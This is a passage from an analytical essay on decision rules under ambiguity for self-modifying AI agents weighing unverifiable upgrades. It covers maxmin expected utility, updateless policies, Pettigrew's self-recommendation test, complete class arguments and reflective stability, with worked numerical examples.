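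But the agent has to consider events that it knows did not happen, so it gives up consequentialism. If it had planned to refuse B, the fixed amount would be 0, the lowest total from accepting A would be −0.03, and the agent would refuse A. Two agents with the same evidence and the same patch on offer would again act differently because they had planned differently for events that did not happen. In the sunk-cost example, the agent that invested likewise bets on black under this update, and the agent that did not invest bets on red. The update also requires a utility function, so an agent cannot revise its beliefs before deciding what it wants.

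A self-modifying agent also has the practical problem of preserving the fixed amounts when it rewrites itself, because its successor needs them to carry out the plan. A rewrite that kept every belief about the present but deleted the record of lost branches would change what the successor did, even though the deletion could look like a harmless way to save memory.

### Choosing a policy once and for all

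An agent could also refuse to update its preferences. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai invented, an agent chooses the policy that looks best by its prior beliefs, then does whatever that policy prescribes for what it observes. Dai did not design the theory for ambiguity. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which an agent that follows either of the two most common decision theories refuses a request that the same theory would have recommended agreeing to beforehand. Agents that use precise probabilities can therefore have trouble keeping their plans too.

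An updateless agent that ranks policies by their lowest expected utility accepts either patch, since that policy is worth +0.05 under every function. We can test whether choosing policies in advance turns the agent into a Bayesian, so that ambiguity aversion appears only when an agent is free to reconsider, by comparing three situations. We assume that the agent can work out which situation it is in before it fixes its policy.

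| What the agent will be offered | Lowest expected utility of accepting | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Only patch A | −0.06 | Refuse |
| Only patch B | −0.06 | Refuse |
| The patch that a fair coin selects | +0.05 | Accept |

No single value of q would justify all three policies. Refusing A when nothing else is on offer requires q to be at most about 0.455, and refusing B requires it to be at least about 0.545. So the updateless agent is still ambiguity-averse, except where two branches of its own policy offset each other. It would accept for the same reason if the third situation replaced the coin with two copies of the agent, each receiving a different patch.

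The opposing view is right only about each of these situations taken alone. A Bayesian with q = 0.4 would act as the agent does in the first, one with q = 0.6 in the second, and one with q = 0.5 in the third. The difference appears only when one compares the agent's behavior across situations.

How much ambiguity aversion remains therefore depends on when the agent fixes its policy and what it knows at that point. Suppose it must do so before learning whether it will be offered A or B. If it gives each offer a probability of 1/2, that uncertainty provides the same hedge as the coin, and it will accept either patch. If it has no probability for which offer will come, the worst case is still a single patch that is probably unsound, and it will refuse. An agent that planned for its whole life, with precise probabilities for the choices ahead, might be able to hedge nearly all of them and behave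 much like a Bayesian. But it would need to foresee those choices, and often nobody foresees an unverifiable upgrade.

### Should the agent run a free test?

Good's theorem shows that an expected-utility maximizer should accept free information. Whether an agent that follows maxmin expected utility should accept a free test depends on what it would do without the test.

In the standard case, the agent would refuse the upgrade without a test, and a free test can't hurt it. Refusing is still worth 0 whatever the result, and the agent will upgrade only if the lowest expected utility given that result is above 0. Its expected utility, averaged over the possible results, is therefore at least 0 under every probability function in the credal set, compared with exactly 0 without the test.

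The agent would not give up anything for the test, however. Suppose the test reveals p exactly. If p is 0.10 or more, the agent refuses the upgrade as before, so the test does not improve the worst case. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would give up about 0.9 for this test. The ambiguity-averse agent would not give up even 0.01, although the test might reveal that p is 0.01 and that the upgrade is worth +9. Its rule gives no weight to the cases where the test would help. None of the methods for keeping plans changes this, because the agent is not breaking a plan.

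A free test can hurt an agent that already intends to upgrade. Suppose the upgrade belongs to a type that fails 8% of the time, so it is worth +2. Half the upgrades of this type use a certain shortcut in their code, and the agent doesn't know whether these fail more or less often than the others. The failure rate with the shortcut could be any x from 0.01 to 0.15, which makes the rate without it 0.16 − x. A free scan would show whether this upgrade uses the shortcut.

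After either scan result, the failure probability will range from 0.01 to 0.15, so the worst-case expected value of upgrading will be −5. The agent would then refuse an upgrade that it was ready to accept before the scan. If it can foresee this but can't commit to its original plan, it will decline the scan, and would give up as much as 2 units of value to avoid it. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over x would still value the upgrade at +2 after either result.

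The agent can avoid this problem by comparing whole plans before it runs the scan. "Upgrade whatever the scan shows" is worth +2 under every function. "Upgrade only if the shortcut is absent" has a worst expectation of −2.5, and so does "upgrade only if the shortcut is present". The agent should choose the first plan, under which the scan makes no difference. If a more informative test made another plan better in the worst case, the agent could choose that plan instead.

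As with Elga's two bets, an agent that can rewrite itself can install the chosen plan as a short instruction. It must do so before it sees the test result, because afterwards the plan will no longer be the best choice under its rule.

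## Would an expected-utility maximizer adopt one of these rules?

An agent that can install a single plan can also replace its whole decision rule. If it currently maximizes expected utility, it will judge this self-upgrade like any other, by whether adopting the new rule has higher expected utility than keeping the old one.

### Choosing a decision rule by expected utility

Pettigrew treats the choice of a decision rule as an ordinary decision problem in which the options are the rules. A state of the world specifies which decision problem the agent will face, which facts relevant to that problem are true, and which option the agent will take if its rule permits more than one. The utility of a rule in a state is the utility, in that state, of the option the agent would choose by following the rule.

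Pettigrew assumes that the agent's credences about the facts are independent of which problem comes up. No rule can then have a higher expected utility than maximizing expected utility with the agent's own credences:

1. Take any one problem and any way of breaking ties. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks an option whose expected utility, by its credences, is the highest available.
2. A rival rule has to pick from the same options. By the same credences, its pick is worth at most as much.
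3. The agent doesn't know which problem it will face, so it averages over the possible problems. A rival that never comes out ahead in a single problem can't come out ahead on average.

The argument works whatever problems the agent expects. In the standard case, a maximizer whose mean for p is 0.08 would evaluate the rules like this:

| Rule adopted | Choice | Expected utility | Expected loss from adopting the rule |
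|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Upgrade | +2 | 0 |
| Minimax regret, comparing expected utilities | Upgrade | +2 | 0 |
| Maximality or E-admissibility, with a fair coin to decide | Either | +1 | 1 |
| Maximin, maxmin expected utility or the status-quo rule | Refuse | 0 | 2 |

The agent loses nothing by adopting minimax regret here, but only because the midpoint of the range happens to be on the same side of the break-even probability as the agent's mean. A maximizer with the 80/20 prior, which has a mean of 0.122, would lose 2.2 by adopting it.

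Maxmin expected utility can also make an agent too willing to upgrade. In the earlier case of the flawed program, a maxmin agent upgraded, while a Bayesian valued keeping the program at −0.9 and upgrading at −2. Adopting the maxmin rule would therefore lower that Bayesian's expected utility by 1.1. If a maximizer expected to face this case and the standard case equally often, the rule would lower its expected utility by an average of 1.55 per decision. Adding problems where the two rules agree would reduce the average loss but never turn it into a gain.

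The proof makes three assumptions. First, the state of the world must not depend on which rule the agent adopts. Pettigrew uses Savage's version of expected utility theory, which assumes this, and leaves other versions for later work. Second, following a rule must take no effort or resources, so that an agent that adopts a rule always picks an option the rule permits. Third, the agent must trust its credences, both now and when it uses them.

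The agent in the proof evaluates every rule by its own credences, so the proof doesn't apply to someone who, like Levi, declines to have a precise credence. Some rival rules also pass the test, because an agent who uses one of them to choose among rules will choose that same rule.

### Rules that act like a different prior

In the standard case, adopting the maxmin rule amounts to adopting a credence of 0.15 in failure. A maximizer would reject a change of credence for the same reason it rejects a change of rule. Pettigrew calculated how much utility an agent with credence p expects to get by maximizing expected utility with credence q, and found that this is highest when q equals p.

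We can easily calculate how much an agent loses by using the wrong credence for upgrades. Suppose its credence in failure is 0.08 for every upgrade it will be offered. The gain from success and the loss from failure always add up to 100, and the break-even probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent switched to a credence of 0.15, it would refuse upgrades with break-even probabilities between 0.08 and 0.15, which are worth accepting at its original credence. The average loss per offer is 50(0.15 − 0.08)², or about 0.25. This loss grows with the square of the error, so a smaller error, such as using a credence of 0.10, would lose only 0.02 per offer.

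Some behavior, such as a maxmin agent's refusal of both upgrade A and upgrade B, matches no single credence. The complete class theorem, which goes back to Wald, applies to such behavior. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it. The essay *Complete Class* proves the theorem for finitely many states and options. It shows that every admissible rule maximizes expected utility under some prior, and that every rule that maximizes expected utility under a prior with no zero probabilities is admissible.

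The essay's example has two possible worlds and three main options, whose utilities in the two worlds are (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2). Neither of the first two options dominates the third, but no prior makes the third the best choice. This is because choosing between the first two with a fair coin flip has an expected utility of 5.5 in both worlds, which dominates (2, 2).

The general proof is geometric:

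1. Plot each option as a point, with its utility in one world on the horizontal axis and its utility in the other on the vertical axis. With random mixtures included, the available points fill a shape without dents.
2. Take an admissible point. Nothing in the shape lies above and to the right of it, because such a point would dominate it.
3. A straight line through the point can therefore separate the shape from the region above and to the right.
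4. The slope of this line fixes the relative weight of the two worlds. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior under which no available option is better than the chosen point.

Refusing both A and B is like choosing (2, 2), because the coin toss between the upgrades dominates it.

A maximizer can also see from the theorem that it can't gain by switching. If a rival rule is dominated, the agent can do better with some other rule. If the rival is undominated, it makes the same choices in that problem as a maximizer with some prior. If that prior differs from the agent's own, the agent expects the rival to do no better than its current rule.

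The theorem is much less informative for an agent that has no prior. Upgrading and refusing are both undominated in the standard case, so each is acceptable under some prior.

The verdict can also depend on how finely the states are divided. In the earlier example, a fair coin selects one of a program's two patches. Accepting the selected patch has an expected value of +0.05 whether A or B is the sound one, so accepting dominates refusing. But if the state also includes the result of the toss, accepting loses 0.50 in the states where the coin selects the wrong patch. Refusing is then no longer dominated, because it is best under a prior on which the coin is rigged toward the wrong patch.

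Domination is also just one of several standards for judging a procedure. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) compare four standards from statistics, including one for tests that must stay valid no matter when the user stops collecting data. They prove that none of the four classes of admissible procedures contains another, and that a prior certifies admissibility only under the standard based on domination. An agent that wants to guarantee a limit on its error rate over an open-ended series of upgrades may therefore have a procedure that is admissible by the agent's own standard even though no prior certifies it.

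### Paranoid Perry and Cautious Caul

Soares noticed that a Bayesian with strange enough beliefs or desires would behave exactly like a maxmin agent, and invented two characters to illustrate this.

Paranoid Perry believes that nature sets every ambiguous probability after Perry has chosen, and always to Perry's disadvantage. If Perry adopts either upgrade, A or B, it expects that upgrade to fail with probability 0.15. Perry therefore maximizes expected utility by refusing both. No single credence about p fits this behavior because, in Perry's view, p depends on what Perry does.

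That belief is hard to defend for upgrades. A's code already exists when Perry decides, so nature would have to change the code afterwards or have predicted the decision.

Cautious Caul has ordinary beliefs about cause and effect but unusual desires. It thinks that every value of p in its range describes a real part of the world, each containing a version of Caul. It cares only about the version with the worst odds, given what it chooses. If it upgrades, that is the version facing p = 0.15, which expects to lose 5, so Caul refuses. It would accept any loss to the luckier versions in exchange for a small gain to the unluckiest one. The numbers +10 and −90 are not really Caul's utilities, because how much Caul cares about each payoff depends on which version receives it.

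Soares regards both characters as consistent but mad. They show that an expected-utility maximizer can be ambiguity averse, but they don't give an ordinary maximizer a reason to adopt the maxmin rule. The agent would have to adopt a belief it thinks false to become Perry, or a goal it doesn't have to become Caul. Judged by its present beliefs and goals, either change would leave it 2 worse off in the standard case.

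### When others respond to the rule

The world sometimes reacts to a maximizer's choices, and then the maximizer may have good reason to change its rule. Perry wrongly assumes that the world always reacts to its choices.

Deterrence is the best-known example. A country that is sure to retaliate may never be attacked, even though retaliating after an attack would only add to the damage. Demski and colleagues point out that agents following causal or evidential decision theory, the two most common versions of expected utility theory, can't make such a threat credible because they wouldn't carry it out. They would benefit from installing a rule that made them retaliate.

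Prediction can have the same effect. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on the result will refuse. If it knows about the game before the toss, it should install a rule to pay after heads.

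A vendor could create a similar incentive for upgrades. Suppose the vendor can read the agent's program and has two versions of the same upgrade. The rough version is the one in the standard case, worth +2 to a maximizer whose mean failure probability is 0.08. The tested version has a known failure probability of 0.05, so it is worth +5. Testing is expensive, so the vendor offers the tested version only to agents that would refuse the rough one. A maxmin agent gets +5 and a maximizer gets +2, so the maximizer would gain 3 by becoming a maxmin agent.

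The maximizer would gain just as much from a narrower rule to refuse rough versions from vendors who can read its program. Adopting maxmin expected utility for every decision would give it the same bargaining power here but lower its expected utility elsewhere. The wider change makes sense only if the agent can't describe in advance the situations where tough bargaining helps.

### Suspicious offers

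Other people can also affect an upgrade's prospects by choosing which ones to offer. Suppose 8% of a vendor's upgrades are faulty and the vendor knows which. It offers 40% of the faulty ones to the agent but only 20% of the sound ones, because it has better uses for those. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an offered upgrade is faulty is

(0.08 × 0.40) / (0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.20) ≈ 0.148.

The upgrade is now worth about −4.8, and the maximizer refuses it. The maximizer's credence has moved almost to the top of the range in the standard case, so it acts much like a maxmin agent.

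If the agent instead picked an upgrade at random from the vendor's stock, its credence in a fault would return to 0.08 and it would accept. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the agent thus gets much of the caution that makes worst-case rules attractive, and applies it only to offers that warrant suspicion. But it needs some estimate of how the vendor selects its offers.

### Effort and corrupted judgment

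Pettigrew grants that an agent might have reason not to use a correct decision theory if it were too hard to compute, but assumes that this problem doesn't arise. Real agents can't make that assumption. In the earlier series of offers, using a fixed credence of 0.10 instead of 0.08 lost only 0.02 per offer. If the effort saved by using the fixed figure were worth more than that, a maximizer should use it.

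Maxmin expected utility might also save effort when the agent knows the ends of a range but would find the mean hard to work out. For a large, structured set of possible programs, though, the results of Kosoy and Pathak suggest that finding the option with the best worst case can be very hard. Saving effort is therefore a reason to adopt a worst-case rule only when that rule is simple.

An agent may also expect its future credences to be untrustworthy. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will tamper with its judgment before the next offer. Tampering would make it accept an upgrade that fails half the time and has an expected utility of −40. Otherwise, it will accept an upgrade worth +2. If it leaves its rule alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 40 = −6.4. Installing a fixed instruction to refuse is worth 0, so it should do that now, while it still trusts itself.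 With these payoffs, the instruction is the better choice whenever the chance of tampering is above about 5%.

A maxmin rule would not necessarily protect this agent. Someone who can corrupt its mean may also be able to narrow its credal set to values near 0.01, and the agent would then accept the bad upgrade under either rule. The instruction has to rely on something the tampering can't change, such as a range the agent wrote down beforehand or a plain ban.

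### Will a maximizer keep its rule?

Everitt and colleagues give precise conditions under which they claim self-modification is harmless. The agent must foresee the effects of its changes, judge them by its current goals and start with an optimal policy. Every policy it later gives itself will then choose equally well by the original utility function in all the situations it actually reaches.

This stability can work against a designer. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may remove a built-in tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. Similarly, a designer can't count on a maximizer to keep an added maxmin rule for upgrades. In the standard case, an agent with a mean of 0.08 would gain 2 by removing the rule first.

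The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops that assumption. Its agents earn up to 1 unit of utility per step and discount future utility by a factor of γ per step. If an agent may choose an action up to ε worse than the best one, the most it can lose through t steps of self-modification is ε/γ^(t−1), capped at the total value available.

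With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the total value available is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.7 by step 50 and the full 10 by step 67. It grows because of discounting. A loss of 1.7 that begins at step 50 counts as only 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a rewrite that causes it.

Mistaken beliefs are less dangerous in this model. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its beliefs about the environment are off by up to 0.01, the possible loss is about 1.65 at every step and doesn't grow, because the agent keeps acting on nearly correct beliefs and never makes a change that looks worse by them. These are worst-case limits, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent does this badly. They also assume that the agent can rewrite anything at any time and that nobody corrects it. Still, a maximizer that knows it optimizes imperfectly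 has a reason to restrict its own rewrites, and the simple proof about choosing rules leaves that reason out.

An agent can also permit its own rule without insisting on it. A satisficer, an agent content with any option that is good enough, will approve another satisficer as its successor. *Reflective stability* explains that it may approve a maximizer too, since a maximizer's results will also be good enough. An agent is reflectively stable only if every successor it builds thinks as it does. Pettigrew's proof establishes only that a maximizer permits its own rule, because a maximizer may be indifferent between that rule and another that makes equally good choices.

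*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a 2026 essay, proves that a leader choosing a successor is stable exactly when the leader maximizes expected utility, with further utility functions to break ties. The successor will face one of several scenarios. Each action leads to a known probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes, and the leader's choices depend only on those distributions. The leader is stable if, whenever some candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice of successor leads to the same overall result as picking that candidate.

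The main step shows why inconsistent tastes are a problem for a leader. Suppose the leader declines to shift some probability from outcome X to outcome Y in scenario 1, and declines to shift the same amount from Y to X in scenario 2.

1. Let scenarios 1 and 2 be equally likely. Candidate one acts like the leader in both. Candidate two acts like the leader in scenario 1 but makes the shift in scenario 2. A stable leader picks candidate one.
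2. Now replace scenario 2 with a scenario in which every action gives the shifted result. Candidate one makes the shift in scenario 1, and candidate two acts like the leader. A stable leader picks candidate two.
3. Overall, candidate one produces the same probabilities in both setups, because the two shifts cancel. So does candidate two. A leader that looks only at probabilities sees the same choice twice and must answer it the same way, so it can't be stable.

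This is a strong result about risk, but it doesn't rule out ambiguity aversion. All the probabilities in the setup are known, and a maxmin agent that knows the probabilities maximizes expected utility.

Demski and colleagues study a maximizer that has to trust its later self. They say a property tiles if an agent with that property has no motive to change it. Their agents are updateless and avoid the Löbian obstacle by reasoning with probabilities.

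The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes a fair world, where results depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Such a world could punish an agent for walking east but not for being written in C++. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior without it. In a fair world the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

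This theorem makes the earlier exceptions much weaker. The vendor and the predictor both respond to what the agent would do, so they are fair. An updateless maximizer that knew about them in advance would refuse the rough upgrade and pay the $10 without changing its rule. Deterrence and prediction therefore give an ordinary maximizer a reason to become updateless but no general reason to become ambiguity-averse.

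But choosing an entire policy at once is unrealistic, and an agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or green button, loses its memory of the choice and presses again. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self has less than a one-third chance of picking green, it will pick red, even though pressing green twice pays more. It would gain by modifying itself to press green.

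Demski and colleagues' most realistic theorem covers agents that choose one action at a time and don't know what they will do later, only that they will use the same procedure. It assumes fairness, no coordination problems, and that each self-modification changes just one response. It also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its future best action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. They call their results mathematical sketches.

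They also expect that better theorems will still have to limit which self-modifications an agent may consider, particularly if it learns from experience. An agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it will have seen only some of the consequences.

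## Would these rules choose themselves?

A decision rule is self-recommending if it permits itself when an agent uses it to choose among decision rules. An expected utility maximizer permits its own rule because it judges every rival by expected utility. Agents that follow other rules will use those rules to judge a change. Some of these rules do not permit themselves, and an agent that follows one and can rewrite itself could replace it.

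### Before the offer arrives

Suppose an agent follows maxmin expected utility and knows that a vendor will soon toss a fair coin and offer it either upgrade A or upgrade B from the earlier examples. The riskier A is, the safer B is, and the agent will refuse whichever one arrives. Before the toss, though, it can compare policies that cover both offers, where p is A's failure probability:

| Policy | Value at p = 0.01 | Value at p = 0.08 | Value at p = 0.15 | Lowest value |
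|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either upgrade | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Accept only A | +4.5 | +1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Accept only B | −2.5 | +1 | +4.5 | −2.5 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the agent's own rule, the best policy is to accept either upgrade, so the agent would do better with a different rule now. For example, it would accept both upgrades if it maximized expected utility with any value of p between 0.06 and 0.10. The status-quo rule also fails here, because an agent that follows it would refuse both offers, although the policy of accepting either is better under every probability function.

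Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, construct a similar case from Ellsberg's urn. A winning bet pays £10, and the bets people usually reject pay an extra £1, win or lose. The agent is equally likely to face a choice between red and black or a choice between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. Under maxmin expected utility, it takes the bet with known odds in each choice. Whatever color is drawn, this averages £5, while taking the other two bets would average £6. An agent that used the same rule to compare policies would therefore reject the only policy the rule allows here.

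### Pettigrew's test

A defender could reply that these problems were picked because the rule does badly on them. Pettigrew had earlier tried a much broader mix of problems. The agent knows it will choose between two options, each with a utility from 0 to 1 in each of two states. It treats all combinations of the four utilities as equally likely and thinks the problem it gets is no evidence about the state. Its credal set allows any probability within some interval for the first state. Pettigrew compares each rule with the midpoint rule, which maximizes expected utility using the middle of that interval.

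The midpoint rule passes its own test, since it is a form of expected utility. The others did badly:

- **Maxmin expected utility** ranks the midpoint rule above itself for every plotted interval that starts at 0, and for the interval from 0.1 to 0.3.
- **Maximality and E-admissibility** permit the same options when there are only two. In every plotted case, the midpoint rule has a higher expected utility than either of them under all the probability functions in the credal set.
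- **Interval dominance** fails for some wide intervals, such as 0.1 to 0.9. For some others the midpoint rule does not exclude it, though another rule might.

The widest interval, from 0 to 1, is simple enough to calculate exactly. Each rule's average utility is then the same in both states, so the agent's credence makes no difference. If the agent tosses a fair coin whenever its rule permits both options, the averages are:

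| Rule | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Midpoint rule | 0.617 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 0.600 |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | 0.583 |
| Interval dominance | 0.567 |

An agent that knew the state would average 0.667, and one that always picked at random would average 0.5. These figures hold under every probability function, so an agent that used any rule in the table to choose among those rules would choose the midpoint rule.

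Pettigrew also tried one credal set with three states and another with three options. All the rivals again ranked the midpoint rule above themselves. With three options, maximality also ranked E-admissibility above itself. An earlier essay, *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022), got the same result with three options and an interval from 0.3 to 0.4. It included the Hurwicz rule applied to expected utilities, which failed as well.

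Pettigrew and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose the agent has a precise probability distribution over a range of problems so varied that exact ties in expected utility have probability zero. Then maxmin expected utility and maximality permit only policies that almost always match those of a maximizer who uses one probability function from the credal set. The proof uses a version of the complete class theorem to show that any other policy, averaged over the possible problems, does worse in every state than some maximizer's policy.

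The difficulty also arises when probabilities are known. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes even when it knows the odds. Suppose someone would choose a 10/11 chance of £5 million over a certain £1 million. They have an 11% chance of facing this choice, and otherwise they receive £1 million. In advance, planning to gamble adds a 1% chance of getting nothing, and many people would rather make sure of the million. Someone with both preferences would plan to take the certain million, but would gamble if the choice arrived. Pettigrew found that an agent using one strongly cautious version of Buchak's rule would prefer a somewhat less cautious version.

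### How the agent picks between permitted options

Whether an agent using maximality or E-admissibility would choose that same rule depends on what it does when the rule permits several options. The 2022 essay assumed that it picks at random. Pettigrew and colleagues instead examine each policy that a permissive rule allows, and they no longer say without qualification that an agent using either rule would reject it.

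In the example with A and B, both rules let the agent accept or refuse each upgrade when it arrives. If the agent uses either rule to compare whole policies instead, it can still permit three of the four policies in the table. Accepting only A is best if p is below 0.06, accepting either is best between 0.06 and 0.10, and accepting only B is best above 0.10. But the agent must exclude refusing both, and it must exclude tossing a coin each time an offer arrives. Tossing a coin is worth +1 under every probability function, while accepting either is worth +2.

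Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 4*, calls a rule strongly self-undermining if it forbids every policy that follows it, and weakly self-undermining if it forbids only some. Maximality and E-admissibility are at worst weakly self-undermining in these cases. Maxmin expected utility is strongly self-undermining in the Ellsberg case, where it forbids the only policy that follows it.

Random picking also causes losses over a longer series of upgrades. Suppose every upgrade in the earlier series of offers, whose break-even probabilities were evenly spread, has the same unknown p between 0.01 and 0.15. An agent that tosses a coin whenever maximality permits both options will do worse than the midpoint rule by about 0.25 per offer, whatever the true p. It can avoid this loss by picking one value of p in advance and using it for every offer.

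Such an agent acts exactly like a maximizer with a precise credence. Pettigrew and colleagues say that under E-admissibility, coordinating choices across problems has value even though the agent will face only one of them. They ask how far this view differs from permissivism, which allows people with the same evidence to adopt different precise credences. One difference is that the agent can treat its chosen p as a device for coordinating its choices, without having to believe that p is more accurate than the others. This answers part of Elga's complaint that the midpoint rule is more precise than the evidence supports.

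The agent may have no precise probabilities for what it will pick. Pettigrew and colleagues consider treating its future choice as a set of possible policies. On their preferred way of extending E-admissibility to such sets, the agent should still settle on one maximizer's policy. Maximality can permit it to leave the choice of policy open, because which policy would be better depends on the probability function used. But it is hard to see how an agent would carry out an imprecise policy, and a programmer would have to specify a procedure for choosing.

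### Rules that ignore probabilities

Maximin passes the test easily. In Pettigrew's setup, the agent might face a problem in which both options are worth 0 in the actual state. Every decision rule then has a worst outcome of 0, so maximin permits them all, including itself. Both options might also be worth 1, so every rule has the same best outcome. Maximax, which ranks options only by their best outcome, therefore permits itself, and so does the Hurwicz rule applied to bare outcomes.

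A pass like this is poor evidence for a rule, since a rule that permitted everything would pass as well. Maximin also permits an agent to choose an option worth 0 in one state and 0.5 in the other when it could have had 0 and 1. Pettigrew therefore adds a requirement to exclude dominated options. The stricter rule still passes:

1. Its worst outcome is 0, like that of every other rule in this setup.
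2. To exclude it, a rival would therefore have to do at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one.
3. In the problem where the rival did better, it would have to pick an option that was at least as good in both states and better in one.
4. The stricter maximin rule would already have excluded the worse option, so no such rival exists.

The same addition works for maximax and Hurwicz's rule.

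Maximin can also pass when the worst outcomes differ. *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022) gives a general argument that no rival has a better worst outcome overall. Such a rival would have to do better than maximin in the very problem where maximin reached its own worst outcome, but maximin would then have selected the rival's option in that problem. In the standard case, adopting maximin leads to a worst outcome of 0 and adopting expected utility may lead to −90, so an agent that follows maximin keeps it.

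### When the agent has reason to become a maximizer

An agent with a credal set may thus have reason, by its own rule, to turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer. It only has to notice that acting on a single precise probability would be a better policy for the choices it expects to face, even if it does not think its evidence supports any such probability.

Whether a maxmin agent should keep its own rule depends on whether the risks offset one another. They do when the vendor may offer either A or B, since a high p is bad for one and good for the other. In the series of upgrades that all share the same p, the risks don't offset because raising p makes every upgrade worse, so any policy that sometimes upgrades has its lowest expected utility at p = 0.15. At that value, maxmin expected utility averages about 36.1 per offer and the midpoint rule about 35.9, so the agent should keep maxmin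 expected utility.

This seriously limits the consequence for self-upgrades. If all rewrites share one danger, such as a flaw in the agent's testing methods, a maxmin agent may have no reason to change its rule. It has more reason to change if some upgrades rely on a technical assumption and others on its opposite. Even then, it could instead install a narrow policy for those upgrades, as long as it could describe them in advance.

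### Does failing the test refute a rule?

Pettigrew argues that a rule that fails the test cannot be correct. A correct theory of rational choice forbids only irrational options, so if the theory forbade an agent to use it, using it would be irrational. But following the correct theory could hardly be irrational. Like the proof for expected utility, this argument assumes that following a rule uses no resources.

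Pettigrew and colleagues add that a rule gives conflicting advice if it doesn't choose itself. They compare it to the philosopher David Lewis's example of a consumer magazine that rates a rival a best buy and itself unacceptable. A reader could hardly trust such a magazine completely.

A defender of maxmin expected utility can reply that the two pieces of advice apply to different situations, because the agent can hedge between A and B only before the vendor's toss. The better policy does not show that refusing A was a mistake for an agent that was never going to be offered B. This reply seems to answer the claim that one failure refutes the rule everywhere. It is weaker for an agent that expects either offer, because that agent can choose its policy while it can still hedge.

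The defender might also restrict the rule to ordinary choices and use another rule for choosing rules. Pettigrew and colleagues object that these theories are meant to cover every decision, and that each choice of policy has the same structure as some ordinary choice. If an agent may accept a coin toss between A and B but must not reason the same way when choosing a rule for handling them, it needs an explanation of the difference.

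Another way out is to let the agent's credences change when it learns which decision problem it faces, even though this is no evidence about the state. An agent offered A could discard the values of p above 0.10 and then accept. Pettigrew and colleagues, discussing risk-sensitive rules, call a similar move a significant bullet to bite. For upgrades, this would be the same wishful thinking as the earlier proposal to drop probability functions in order to save a plan.

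Finally, the agent can use its rule to choose a policy and then stick to it by resolute choice. Pettigrew argues in his lecture that for imprecise credences this amounts to permissivism. The agent can keep its credal set, but wherever the theorem applies, its actions match those of some maximizer.

The test also needs an exception for expected utility. A maximizer may gain by changing its rule when others respond to that rule, as in the example of the vendor who reads the agent's program. Pettigrew and colleagues set these cases aside because the choice of rule then changes which problems the agent will face. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that failing the test is damaging only when the choice of rule has no such effects. In those cases, failure matters for a self-modifying agent whether or not it refutes the rule as a theory of rationality, because by its current standard the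 agent should already install a different rule.

### Uncertainty about future problems

Pettigrew's original test gives the agent imprecise credences about the state but a precise, uniform distribution over future problems. This combination is odd, because an agent that cannot put a number on an upgrade's chance of failure will often find it just as hard to predict which upgrades it will come across next year.

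The result for maxmin expected utility depends on the assumption that the vendor tosses a fair coin. Suppose instead that the agent has only a range for the chance that the offer will be A. It keeps the full range for p and treats every combination of p and the chance of A as possible. Accepting whichever upgrade is offered still has a positive worst-case expectation if the range for the chance of A lies between about 0.36 and 0.64. If the range extends further in either direction, the worst-case expectation falls below zero. Refusing both upgrades is then the best policy, and maxmin expected utility permits the agent to keep using it as its decision rule.

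For E-admissibility, a credal set over problems makes less difference. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that if every probability function treats the problem and the state as independent, the rule permits only policies that match a maximizer using one of those functions. So the rule still forbids tossing a coin in each problem if every function gives some probability to problems that require coordination. They extend the result to cases where the problem is evidence about the state and the agent updates each function by Bayes' rule. Maximality can permit more policies, because it rules out a policy only if a single alternative is better under every function, and the functions may now disagree about which problems matter most.

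Maximality may not exclude a policy even when the distribution is precise. In the Ellsberg case, it excludes the usual choices when both problems are equally likely, but it excludes nothing if one of them has a probability of 0.1.

Pettigrew and colleagues reply that it would be troubling if an agent had to give up its rule once it had enough evidence to form precise probabilities over problems. A vendor's records could supply such evidence without revealing anything about p. The worry is fair for an agent with that evidence, but it doesn't give an agent that still has no idea what will be on offer any reason to change rules. Such an agent also cannot treat a uniform distribution over problems as neutral, for the same reasons it could not when estimating p.

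### The status of minimax regret

Pettigrew does not test minimax regret. The version that compares expected utilities under each value of p looks promising, because with two options it makes the same choices as the midpoint rule, which passes when rules are judged by expected utility. But a minimax-regret agent must judge whole rules by their largest regret, and there are many possible rules, so the result for two options does not settle which one it should choose.

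In the series of upgrades with a shared p and a uniform spread of break-even probabilities, minimax regret does recommend itself:

1. The agent accepts an upgrade if its break-even probability is above 0.08. This gives it an expected regret of 50 × 0.07² = 0.245 per offer at p = 0.01 and the same at p = 0.15. Its regret is lower in between.
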